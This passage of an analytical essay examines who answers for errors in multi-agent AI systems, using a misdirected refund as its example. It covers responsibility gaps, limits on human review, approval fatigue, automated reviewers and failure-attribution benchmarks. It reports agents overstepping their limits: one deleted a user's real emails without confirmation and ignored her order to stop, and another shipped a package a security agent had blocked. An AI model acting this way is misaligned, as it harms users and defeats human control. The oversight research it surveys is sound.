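So the key lemma fails for likely outcomes, and the axioms can conflict over unlikely outcomes even when no AI is involved. Neither case shows that autonomous agents make responsibility disappear.

### Larger loops and simulated systems

The threshold also changes with the size of the loop in a surprising direction. When autonomy is 0.8, the formula gives these results:

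| Members of the loop | Threshold | Most they can bear together | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 0 |

In this model, responsibility becomes easier to assign as more people take part, because each new member can carry another 0.2. Thompson worried that it would become harder. The shop could close its gap by adding two employees to the loop, even if they understood the agents no better than the manager does. Most people would expect adding two poorly informed participants to make matters worse.

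Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems, and every system fell on the predicted side of the threshold. But they calculated the unassigned share with the theorem's formula, so this result seems guaranteed. They acknowledge that the experiments test only the model's internal consistency and that nobody has yet estimated these autonomy figures for real systems.

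Tibebu and Shemtaga's worked examples do not supply the missing evidence. In an imagined hospital, two AI models and a physician form a loop with an autonomy of 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.667. A trading firm with eight agents comes closer, at 0.621, but crosses the threshold only after they raise the agents' autonomy to 0.7, which leaves 10% of the responsibility unassigned.

The paper is more persuasive about loops. If the manager's limits depend on a forecast that depends on her earlier limits, the separate effects of manager and agents need not add up to the total effect. There may then be no exact contribution from each party for an investigator to find. That is a good reason to keep such loops slow enough for someone to watch, and perhaps to hold their members responsible together.

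*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) is more optimistic about calculating individual shares. It proposes recording how an agent reached its result, estimating which recorded states signalled a risk of failure, and assigning responsibility for them to the parties that built, deployed or used the agent. In its example, an agent carries out a task over several web pages. The user's share stays negligible unless she authorised the action or was told of the risk, and a fixed rule assigns any remainder to an institutional party. This is much like a company agreeing to pay for losses that nobody could have predicted. The rule gives the victim someone to approach, though no calculation shows that the institution deserved the remainder.

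### Whether responsibility drains away along a chain

Agents can also form a one-way chain, in which each passes its work to the next. For example, one model drafts a plan, another retrieves data and a tool acts on the result. SmarterArticles describes a 2026 framework from the journal *Digital Society* that identifies a "responsibility cascade" in such workflows, where moral responsibility supposedly diminishes with each step.

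The picture fits how people in a chain often feel. The manager who wrote the refund policy did not choose the wrong record, and the vendor did not know there was a choice to make. Chockler and Halpern's idea of blame also gives the picture some support, because a person may be less likely to foresee a harm when more steps lie between her and it. If she had an independent 0.8 probability of foreseeing what came next at each of five handovers, her probability of foreseeing the whole sequence would be only about 0.33.

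But the manager's degree of responsibility need not fall at all. If the payment would have failed without the limit she set, she made a difference, whether three agents or thirty came after her. Her blame falls only if she had no reason to expect trouble from a long chain, and someone who connects thirty agents and can't say what they will do together has good reason to expect it. She also could have taken the safer option of connecting fewer agents or making the last one wait for approval.

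An August 2026 article on AIhub lists three causes of what it calls an accountability vacuum: no single actor controls every link in the chain, agents act faster than humans can intervene, and laws written for human decisions do not fit systems of many agents. These are serious obstacles to finding and stopping the people at fault, but none implies that no one is at fault. Engineers and legislators can do something about all three.

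### Gaps that may not exist, or may not matter

Several philosophers think it is a mistake to look for missing responsibility at all. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI does not cause a responsibility gap. Peter Königs questions whether such gaps are a real problem, and Tibebu and Shemtaga group him with those who think existing institutions can absorb any remaining uncertainty. According to their summary, Daniel Tigard proposes a corrective, forward-looking kind of responsibility.

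Tigard's proposal is useful because it gives people something to do when nobody could have foreseen an error. Even if neither manager could have predicted that the search would confuse two customers, both know it now and are responsible for preventing a repeat. But this is the active responsibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished from culpability, so it leaves open whether anyone was to blame for the first mistake. That question may matter more to the first customer than to the second.

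Königs's doubt is strongest where individual shares of blame fall short of the harm, as Thompson conceded they sometimes do. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) surveys such cases, including the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand flight into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, which killed all 257 people on board. The airline's staff had changed the route coordinates without telling the crew. Many people feel that such a disaster calls for more blame than the individual mistakes deserve, and they want someone to be punished or to apologise.

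That feeling depends on the assumption that blame should match the size of the harm. Someone who rejects the assumption can say that a clerk who forgets to pass on a message has done the same wrong whether the plane lands safely or crashes. She deserves the same modest blame either way, and the rest of the loss is a misfortune for which no one is to blame, so no responsibility has gone missing. This view is coherent and protects people from blame they don't deserve, but it is hard for the bereaved to accept. It is also less convincing when an organisation could have caught the mistake with a simple check, because its managers also had a chance to prevent the harm.

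An organisation can also provide some of what the individuals cannot. In 2019, forty years after the crash, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, apologised to the families for the actions of the airline, which the state owned at the time of the crash. She was born after it happened, and nobody thought she was to blame.

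## Can one person oversee many agents?

A person who agrees to answer for AI agents has to know something about what they do, but has limited time to find out. Suppose the shop runs ten agents that each make 30 decisions an hour. If the supervising manager needs four minutes to check a decision properly, he can check 15 of the 300 decisions made each hour, or 5%. Checking them all would take two people per agent, or 20 in total. If he tried to do it alone, he would have 12 seconds for each decision.

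If 1% of the decisions are wrong, the ten agents make 24 mistakes in an eight-hour day. A manager who checks decisions at random and spots every mistake in them will find about one of the 24.

This calculation assumes four minutes for every decision, whether the agent is refunding 5 euros or 4,000. How many agents one person can oversee therefore depends on whether the shop can tell in advance which decisions need a human.

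Software companies already face this problem. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's amended filing for a stock market listing. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. If an engineer could read a day's code in ten minutes in 2024, reading a day's code at the same speed would now take more than seven and a half hours.

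Lines of code are a crude measure, since some lines need much less attention than others. The Decoder reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter but cautioned that the real gain in productivity was unclear. Neither figure measures how much of the code a person read.

### Approval without understanding

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes what happens to approval when decisions arrive faster than anyone can check them. It compares G, the rate at which agents produce decisions that need approval, with H, the rate at which a person can really verify them. In the shop, G is 300 an hour and H is 15.

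While agents produce decisions more slowly than the reviewer can examine them, he can study each one, and his approval means that he understood it. Once their rate exceeds his by a large enough factor, he no longer has time to understand what he approves. He relies on quicker signs, such as a green tick for passing an automated test. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review, and it leaves the same record as if he had studied the decision.

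They define a responsibility vacuum as a decision that takes effect even though nobody has both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. Capacity here means the ability to work out, in the time available, what went into the decision and how it could go wrong. A vacuum can arise even if everyone follows the procedure and all the software works as designed.

Organisations often respond to a failure by adding another automated check, which Romanchuk and Bondar think can widen the gap. The reviewer has the same hour but one more result to read. Results take less time to read than code, so he spends less of the hour on the code and eventually gets out of the habit of reading it, which lowers H as well. Each check also covers only what somebody thought to test, as when the payments agent confirmed only that the account existed.

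Their remedy is to change which decisions need individual approval, or to make someone answer for a batch of decisions or a whole system. In the shop, for example, the team in charge of refunds would answer for each week's output. One person might understand how a system produces refunds, even if she cannot understand each one.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue from schematic examples and do not measure G, H or the point at which review becomes a ritual. It is clear enough that a person cannot understand 300 decisions an hour, but the claim about automated checks needs a study. A test that reliably blocks payments to the wrong account might widen the vacuum by leaving the reviewer knowing less about each payment, but it would also leave fewer bad payments to answer for.

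Some evidence suggests that reviewers do rely on such signals. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of 17 experienced developers, reports that developers used test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct. The sample is too small to show how common this habit is.

### What people do when an agent asks permission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the aid failed to point out and followed its bad advice even when other instruments contradicted it. They did worse at monitoring than participants who had no aid.

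A much larger experiment tested people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before it ran a command on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer, a separate AI model that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

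The testers would have added little as a second line of defence. The reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those.

However, they were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also sells the product that did well. Commenting on the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval fails as a safeguard. But he points to the 11% of commands the reviewer let through, and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider claims about resisting attacks.

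In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A quarter of sessions begin with the prompts switched off. The 39% rejection rate for the plans Claude shows users before starting a task is more revealing. Plans may simply need more correction, but people also seem more willing to judge one large proposal than hundreds of small ones.

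People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching and stepping in when necessary, or giving Claude harder tasks. The interruption rates don't show how many bad actions users missed.

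Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other developers had built on its models. A human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so these percentages are upper limits. However, it could also miss a review that took place later. If the pattern is right, people were least involved in the tasks where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

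*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, distinguishes reviewing an agent's code from checking the actions it asks to take. Reviewing the code does not reveal everything the agent did while writing it, such as reading a password or deleting a file. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 64% of all developers.

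Developers who knew about the dangers were less careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy use does not seem to explain the difference, which remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

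The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample does not represent developers in general. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots and suspiciously fast answers. Their results show associations but do not establish causes.

All this supports Farrag and Saber's point that an approval does not show what the person understood. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task, and they warn designers of permission systems that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. A court or an employer reading a log of approvals should also consider that possibility.

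### Choosing what to check

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) treats overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention. The shop could begin by deciding which actions need approval. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, the shop's ten agents would take two or three irreversible actions an hour, and the manager could check them all in about ten minutes.

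If each agent makes 30 decisions an hour and each check takes four minutes, the number of agents one person can cover is 0.5 divided by the share of decisions that reach her:

| Share of decisions that reach a person | Agents one person can cover |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 2% | 25 |
| 0.8% | about 62 |

These are averages, and they leave no time for anything else. Agents that move money will also take far more irreversible actions than agents that edit code. If agents share a fault, many may need attention in the same minute.

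*Escalation rules* define when an agent should stop and ask a person. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic acknowledges it may not have stopped at the right moments. An agent won't ask about a problem it misses, so a rule works best when based on something software can count, such as the number of matching records. The rule must also be selective, because a manager who receives 50 false alarms may treat the next one the way Anthropic's testers treated their prompts.

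*Sampling* suits mistakes that the shop can still correct. A random sample also measures how well the system works, but showing that errors are rare takes many checks. If the manager checks 100 random decisions and finds no mistakes, he can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. With 2,400 decisions a day, that still allows up to about 72 mistakes a day. To lower the limit to 0.1%, he would need about 3,000 checks without a mistake, which would take 200 hours.

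*Limits set in advance* don't require anyone to pay attention when an agent acts, but they have to cap the right quantity. The shop caps each refund at 5,000 euros. If all 300 hourly decisions were refunds at that limit, the agents would pay out 1.5 million euros in an hour without breaking the rule. A cap on the hourly total would limit the loss even if every other check failed.

Software also has to enforce the limit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking her, and did not stop when she told it to.

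Yan tested whether ordinary people set useful limits. In a simulation, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action, and a second decided only those that an AI reviewer referred to them. A third set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

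The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided every action and 54% in the group with the AI reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. No real money or messages were at stake, and Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group later without random assignment. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about limits that mostly require the assistant to ask.

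*Automated reviewers* can look at every action without tiring. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, skip the review. For the rest, a fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower step reasons about what the filter flagged. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to a human.

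One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the misdirected refund. A user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The reviewer is meant to block this, since the job might belong to someone else. Chains of agents need an extra check because an agent receives its orchestrator's instruction as if a user had written it, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic has the reviewer examine a task when the orchestrator hands it over, and again when the result comes back.

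In an early test, the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. An automated reviewer can't be held accountable for a payment it allows, so somebody has to be accountable for relying on it.

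### Answering for the limits

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes setting limits the core of the overseer's job. Before the agents start, she writes down what they are for, what they may and may not do, what should guide them in unclear cases, and when they must hand control back. These instructions resemble a military commander's intent, with software enforcing part of them. Afterwards she inspects what the agents did and revises the instructions. Baum and colleagues argue that such oversight is compatible with Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

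One example is an agent that handles email for the head of a research group. It declines meetings, each time for a sensible reason, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. Nobody approving the refusals one at a time would have seen this pattern, but the head of the group can see it by reading the week's refusals together, and can then tell the agent to give students priority.

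If harm occurs anyway, Baum and colleagues hold that she owes an explanation for it, even if she did nothing wrong, as long as her role required her to guard against that kind of harm. They call this strict moral answerability. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person cannot answer for harm she had no chance to foresee at the time. Baum and colleagues, following earlier work by Maximilian Kiener, reply that she had a chance beforehand, when she could take precautions against that type of harm.

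She can be answerable in this sense without being to blame, since she may be able to show that the limits she set were reasonable or that she could not have been expected to notice the gap in them. If her instructions were sound but the software failed to follow them, its provider must also answer. Baum and colleagues treat both as fully answerable, so neither can reduce their own share by pointing to the other's.

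This seems fair to someone who set the limits herself. The director never saw the payment to the wrong Anna Keller, but she could have required a match with the order number. It would be unfair to hold the supervising manager to the same standard, because his colleague wrote the limit he works under. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an overseer's instructions often repeat constraints that her employer or a regulator imposed. She can explain how she applied those constraints, but whoever imposed them should have to defend them.

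For it to be fair to hold her accountable, she needs the power to tighten a limit immediately and to reduce the number of agents. She must also be able to refuse a launch, because Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should not deploy high-risk agents until effective oversight is possible. She needs records that link each action to the rule that allowed it and reveal patterns across thousands of actions. Blocked payments and customer complaints would show her where the limits are wrong. Many organisations may lack such records, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

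Written limits and inspection reports can also become a ritual. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and Yan's experiment shows how hard it is for overseers to notice. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, including those who wrote rules and blocked the least. A better sign of control is whether inspection ever leads the overseer to change a limit. If the director has read reports for a year without changing any limits, either the agents have performed remarkably well or she hasn't inspected their work properly.

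Baum and colleagues' account covers one person who oversees one or more agents. It leaves out systems in which agents negotiate with each other and organisations in which several people share the oversight. The shop has several people, and its agents pass work along a chain, so a limit on each agent may not be enough. The refund went wrong at the handovers, so the director would also have to limit and inspect those. If she has no time for that, the shop should give her help or run fewer agents.

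## How a team's structure affects its errors and the search for their source

The director could also change how the agents pass work to one another. Everything now goes through the orchestrator, but she could instead let the agents question each other directly, or have several of them do the same task separately. Her choice would affect how often the team makes mistakes and how easily she can trace them to their source.

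### An orchestrator, peers or no communication

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team had the same tools as a single agent and divided the same total amount of computation among its members.

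Some teams had an orchestrator that divided the task, checked the results and combined them. In others, the agents debated as peers until they reached a consensus. In a third kind of team, the agents never communicated, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. The table shows how each team's success rate differed from a single agent's on five of the six sets. The differences are relative, so −50% means the team succeeded half as often as the single agent.

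| Task | Single agent's success rate | With an orchestrator | Peers | No communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Planning | 56.8% | −50% | −42% | −70% |

An orchestrator helped most with financial analysis, where the agents could work in parallel. One read the news about a merger, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In the planning tasks, which involved crafting objects in Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. In a team, the orchestrator had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, though neither job needed its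 own agent, and the team used much of its computation on messages. On the sixth set, which involved typing commands into a computer, teams with an orchestrator did 19% worse than a single agent.

Teams rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded at more than about 45% of the tasks. Of the study's findings, this one held up best in the statistical checks. Newer models succeed alone at many more tasks, so the benefit of a team may now justify its extra messages less often. However, the shop can't just replace its team with one agent, because a vendor owns the payments agent.

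The study estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text in the agents' logs. It calls this "error amplification" and puts it at 17.2 for teams without communication and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. These figures don't mean that the first kind of team made four times as many mistakes. In the study's summary figures, teams without communication failed at 63% of tasks, single agents at 53%, teams with an orchestrator at 54% and peers at 52%.

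An orchestrator did reduce one kind of error that matters for the refund, in which agents left out a fact that they had already established and that a later step needed. The rate of such omissions was 8.3% with an orchestrator, 11.2% among peers and 24.1% without communication. The shop's system made this kind of error even though it has an orchestrator, which had the order number but never compared it with the record. Passing every message through one agent therefore helps only if that agent makes the right comparison.

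Neither central coordination nor direct contact between agents did better overall in a later test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) gave teams data requests to answer while new specialist agents kept joining.

### A coordinating agent is not an accountable person

When every message passes through an orchestrator, an investigator knows where to start reading. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) recommends this structure partly because it "localizes responsibility", and describes teams of peers as harder to audit. In Porter and colleagues' terms, however, the structure localises only causes and tasks, because nobody can hold software accountable. If the log shows that the orchestrator made the error, the director still has to ask who wrote its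 instructions, who tested it and who let it send payments.

Kim and colleagues' results neither support nor count against the idea of one accountable human, because a team's structure doesn't determine whether anyone answers for it. The director could answer for a team of peers, and a careless firm could run an orchestrator without making anyone answerable for it. An orchestrator made planning much worse, but that doesn't mean planning agents need no one to answer for them.

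A central agent can also do more damage when it is wrong. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on agent teams, says that orchestrators keep planning consistent but warns that they can become single points of failure. Anyone who relies on an orchestrator to catch other agents' mistakes also needs a way to catch the mistakes it makes itself.

### Design, coordination and checking

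The best-known classification of these failures comes from Mert Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It covers 1,642 records from seven frameworks for building agent teams and distinguishes 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) explains the three groups into which they fall:

- *System design*: an agent departs from its task or role, or has no rule for when to stop.
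- *Misalignment between agents*: an agent ignores what another has told it, restarts the conversation or drifts away from the task.
- *Task verification*: nobody checks the result, or the check is wrong or incomplete.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an early version, based on just over 200 records, put 42% of failures in the first group, 37% in the second and 21% in the third. People still cite these figures, but *Maat* (2026) notes that the latest revision has different percentages. The early figures also depend on which frameworks and tasks the researchers chose, so they are of little use for predicting how often a particular company's agents will fail in each way.

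The refund fits all three groups. The shop designed a system that could pay a refund based only on a name, the orchestrator did not pass on the order number, and the payments agent checked only that the account existed. The classification shows the director three places where she could have prevented the error, but not which of the people behind them was most at fault.

A team's structure influences which failures are likely. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents estimated probabilities under different arrangements. In one case, agents that criticised each other's answers abandoned a correct minority view. In another, agents working in sequence reached a confident estimate because the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, but they suggest that a team of peers needs a way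 to preserve dissent and that a sequence needs checks between its stages.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) recounts that Cemri and colleagues doubted better models would remove all such failures, since a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. Some newer evidence for this comes from Shekkizhar and colleagues, who recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. They found no case of an agent going back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they checked each other's work reliably only where the system enforced it. In one software task, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway, because the message could not stop the release.

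Software did much of the sorting of these runs, and Shekkizhar and colleagues claim to show only which failures occur, not how often. Still, the runs give the director another reason to build her checks into the system rather than rely on agents to question each other.

### Finding the agent and the step

After a failure, engineers usually read the log to find which agent went wrong and when, a slow task called failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a particular question, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

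Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to do the same job. The best score was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step, achieved by different methods. A model that read the whole log at once was best at naming the agent, presumably because it could compare all the agents. A model that read one step at a time and stopped when it saw a mistake was better at finding the step. On the shorter logs, reading everything at once found the right step less often than random guessing would have.

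These scores come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Zhang and colleagues also tried Llama and Qwen models and two models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which were not consistently better. All the methods got worse as logs grew longer, and for logs of 93 to 130 steps they almost never found the right step.

The methods did better when they analyzed many failures together. For Magentic-One, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures. That is enough for an engineer deciding what to improve first, but much less useful to Anna Keller, who wants to know what happened to her own refund.

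### The cost of missing inputs

Who&When's logs show what each agent wrote, but not all the input it had when writing. Suppose the shop's log shows only that the retrieval agent returned a customer record. The director can't tell whether the orchestrator sent an order number that the retrieval agent ignored, or sent only a name. She should repair the retrieval agent in the first case and the orchestrator in the second.

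In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers could not reliably trace at least 21% of the failures in Who&When to their source from the outputs alone. They built a new dataset, TraceElephant, from 220 failures in three systems, one of which is a single agent whose planning and tool-using parts they treat separately. Their software recorded every request and reply between the agents and the language model, along with the agents' instructions, settings and tool results.

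With these full records, the best method that only read the log named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its scores fell to 54% and 17%, so the missing information mattered more for finding the step than for finding the agent. Most of the tests again used GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 also did relatively well, and the smaller Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B did worse.

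Knowing the correct answer to the original task also helped. Without it, the scores for full records were 59.1% and 26.1%. Once the real Anna Keller complained, the shop would have this advantage because it would know which account should have received the money.

Early mistakes were particularly hard to find. In Magentic-One, the method located 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later. This is a problem for anyone who relies on an orchestrator, because the orchestrator makes the plan, and most of Magentic-One's failures began early.

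Chen and colleagues also let a method rerun the system from a suspected step with the mistake corrected and examine the next three steps, which raised the score for steps to 33.3%. But a rerun may not repeat the original reasoning. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026), a system of ten agents gave the same verdict every time when the researchers set the models to vary as little as possible, but by the study's strict standard, none of the multi-agent systems reproduced the process behind its verdict. If the shop repeated the refund and the money went to the same wrong account, that wouldn't prove that the agents had got there in the same way, so the director needs a record of the original run.

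Newer methods do better on the older dataset, Who&When. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to list possible mistakes, work out which steps depended on them, and estimate how the result would change if each were corrected. On the short logs, which average about nine steps, it found the right step 53.2% of the time with DeepSeek R1. On the long logs, which average about 52 steps, its best score was 24.1%, with GPT-5. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) also uses the team's communication structure as evidence, which earlier methods mostly left out. The strongest models of late 2026 may well exceed all of these scores.

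At TraceElephant's level of accuracy, a tool would identify the wrong agent in about 34 of every 100 failures. An engineer can tolerate that error rate because she can test a suggested repair before adopting it. A company that used the same results to demand money from a vendor or discipline an employee would often accuse the wrong party. Wang and colleagues say that their method should assist human analysis and is not "an automated mechanism for judgment or accountability".

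### When a missed check becomes the cause

These scores also assume that each failure has one right answer, but people don't always agree on what it is. Chen and colleagues measured the initial agreement among the three experts who labelled TraceElephant's failures as 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts then discussed the doubtful cases until they were unanimous, so a method's score partly measures how well it predicts the outcome of that discussion.

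The two datasets also use different definitions of the cause. Zhang and colleagues look for mistakes whose correction would have turned failure into success, and choose the earliest. Chen and colleagues take each agent's role into account. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent with the explicit job of catching such errors misses it, they label the later agent as the cause, because the failure could still have been avoided until then.

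In the refund case, Zhang and colleagues' rule would probably select the orchestrator's first request, which asked for a record by name even though the orchestrator had the order number. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the answer depends on whose job it was to check that the record matched the order. Nobody had that job, so the rule would probably still select the orchestrator. Suppose the vendor had agreed that its payments agent would do the check, and the shop had sent the agent the order number. If the agent then skipped the check, it would be the cause. If the shop instead required the supervising manager to approve every refund, and the rule also covered people, the manager would be the cause.

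The orchestrator and the retrieval agent could have written the same messages in each version. The cause changes only because someone assigned a duty differently. Chen and colleagues' rule is therefore a decision about responsibility as well as a way to measure performance.

The rule is reasonable for engineers. A system has a checker because its other parts will sometimes be wrong, and repairing a checker that lets errors through may prevent many different failures. A similar rule can reasonably apply to people. Abarca didn't write the faulty code at TSB, but it was his job to find out whether his supplier's assurances were sound.

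As a rule for blaming people, it leaves out too much, because it covers whether someone had the job of checking but not whether he had the knowledge, power and time to do it. The supervising manager, for example, would have 12 seconds for each decision, and his daily list doesn't show order numbers. A company could also use the rule to protect itself by giving one employee the duty to check everything and then blaming her for each failure.

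A single label also leaves out everyone else's part, although any one of several parties could have prevented the refund error. Even if a checker failed, somebody still designed a search that confuses customers. The datasets also don't allow for the possibility, which Tibebu and Shemtaga raised, that part of the responsibility belongs to nobody. A more useful report for the director would list every point at which someone could have prevented the error and who controlled each one.

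Wang and colleagues give an example in which labeling one error as the source of a failure conceals two others that contributed to it. One agent returned incomplete information about a programming language, the orchestrator passed it on unchecked, and a third agent made up an answer to fill the gap. Correcting either of the first two errors would have improved the result without fully repairing it. Wang and colleagues choose the third agent's invention as the source because correcting it would have helped most. A manager could accept that choice and still want to know why the orchestrator passed on incomplete information.

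### Records that cross company boundaries

TraceElephant's researchers could record everything because they ran the systems themselves. The shop can do the same for its orchestrator and its retrieval agent. It knows what it sent to the payments agent and what came back, but the vendor holds the rest of the record. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this a broken attribution chain. Nobody can join the companies' logs together, even if each company keeps excellent ones.

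*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes evidence that a company followed a procedure from evidence that lets someone reconstruct a decision. The vendor might satisfy an auditor's checklist by proving that its agent verified the account, without revealing what information the agent had received. Solozobov, an independent researcher, thinks chains of agents break up decisions and evidence so badly that existing ways of recording decisions fail. He reached this view by analysing his own framework and did not test it on working systems. TraceElephant suggests that the difficulty is smaller inside one organisation, where engineers can capture the whole exchange. Between companies, engineers also need each other's cooperation.

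The shop's and the vendor's records first need shared identifiers. The refund should carry one reference number through every handover, so that an investigator can match the shop's entry to the vendor's. Each agent also needs a verifiable identity, as Srinivasan proposed, and that identity has to be traceable to the company that runs the agent. Otherwise, as Reid and colleagues point out, a reconstructed record may end at an agent that belongs to none of the participants.

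The companies then have to record each handover in enough detail. For the refund, they should log the customer record and order number that the orchestrator sent, the time, the version of the payments agent, the checks it ran and their results, and the authority for the payment. Shekkizhar and colleagues found final records that no longer showed whose instructions an agent had been following. The companies also need to define terms the same way. If the shop uses "verified account" to mean that the account belongs to the customer, and the vendor means only that it exists, readers will misunderstand the logs even if both are complete.

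Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log that reveals any tampering, in which each company signs the records of its own agents. A signature here is a cryptographic mark that only the company can produce but anyone can verify. It commits the company to what it recorded, so the company can't quietly replace the record after a dispute begins, but it doesn't prove that an agent did what the record describes.

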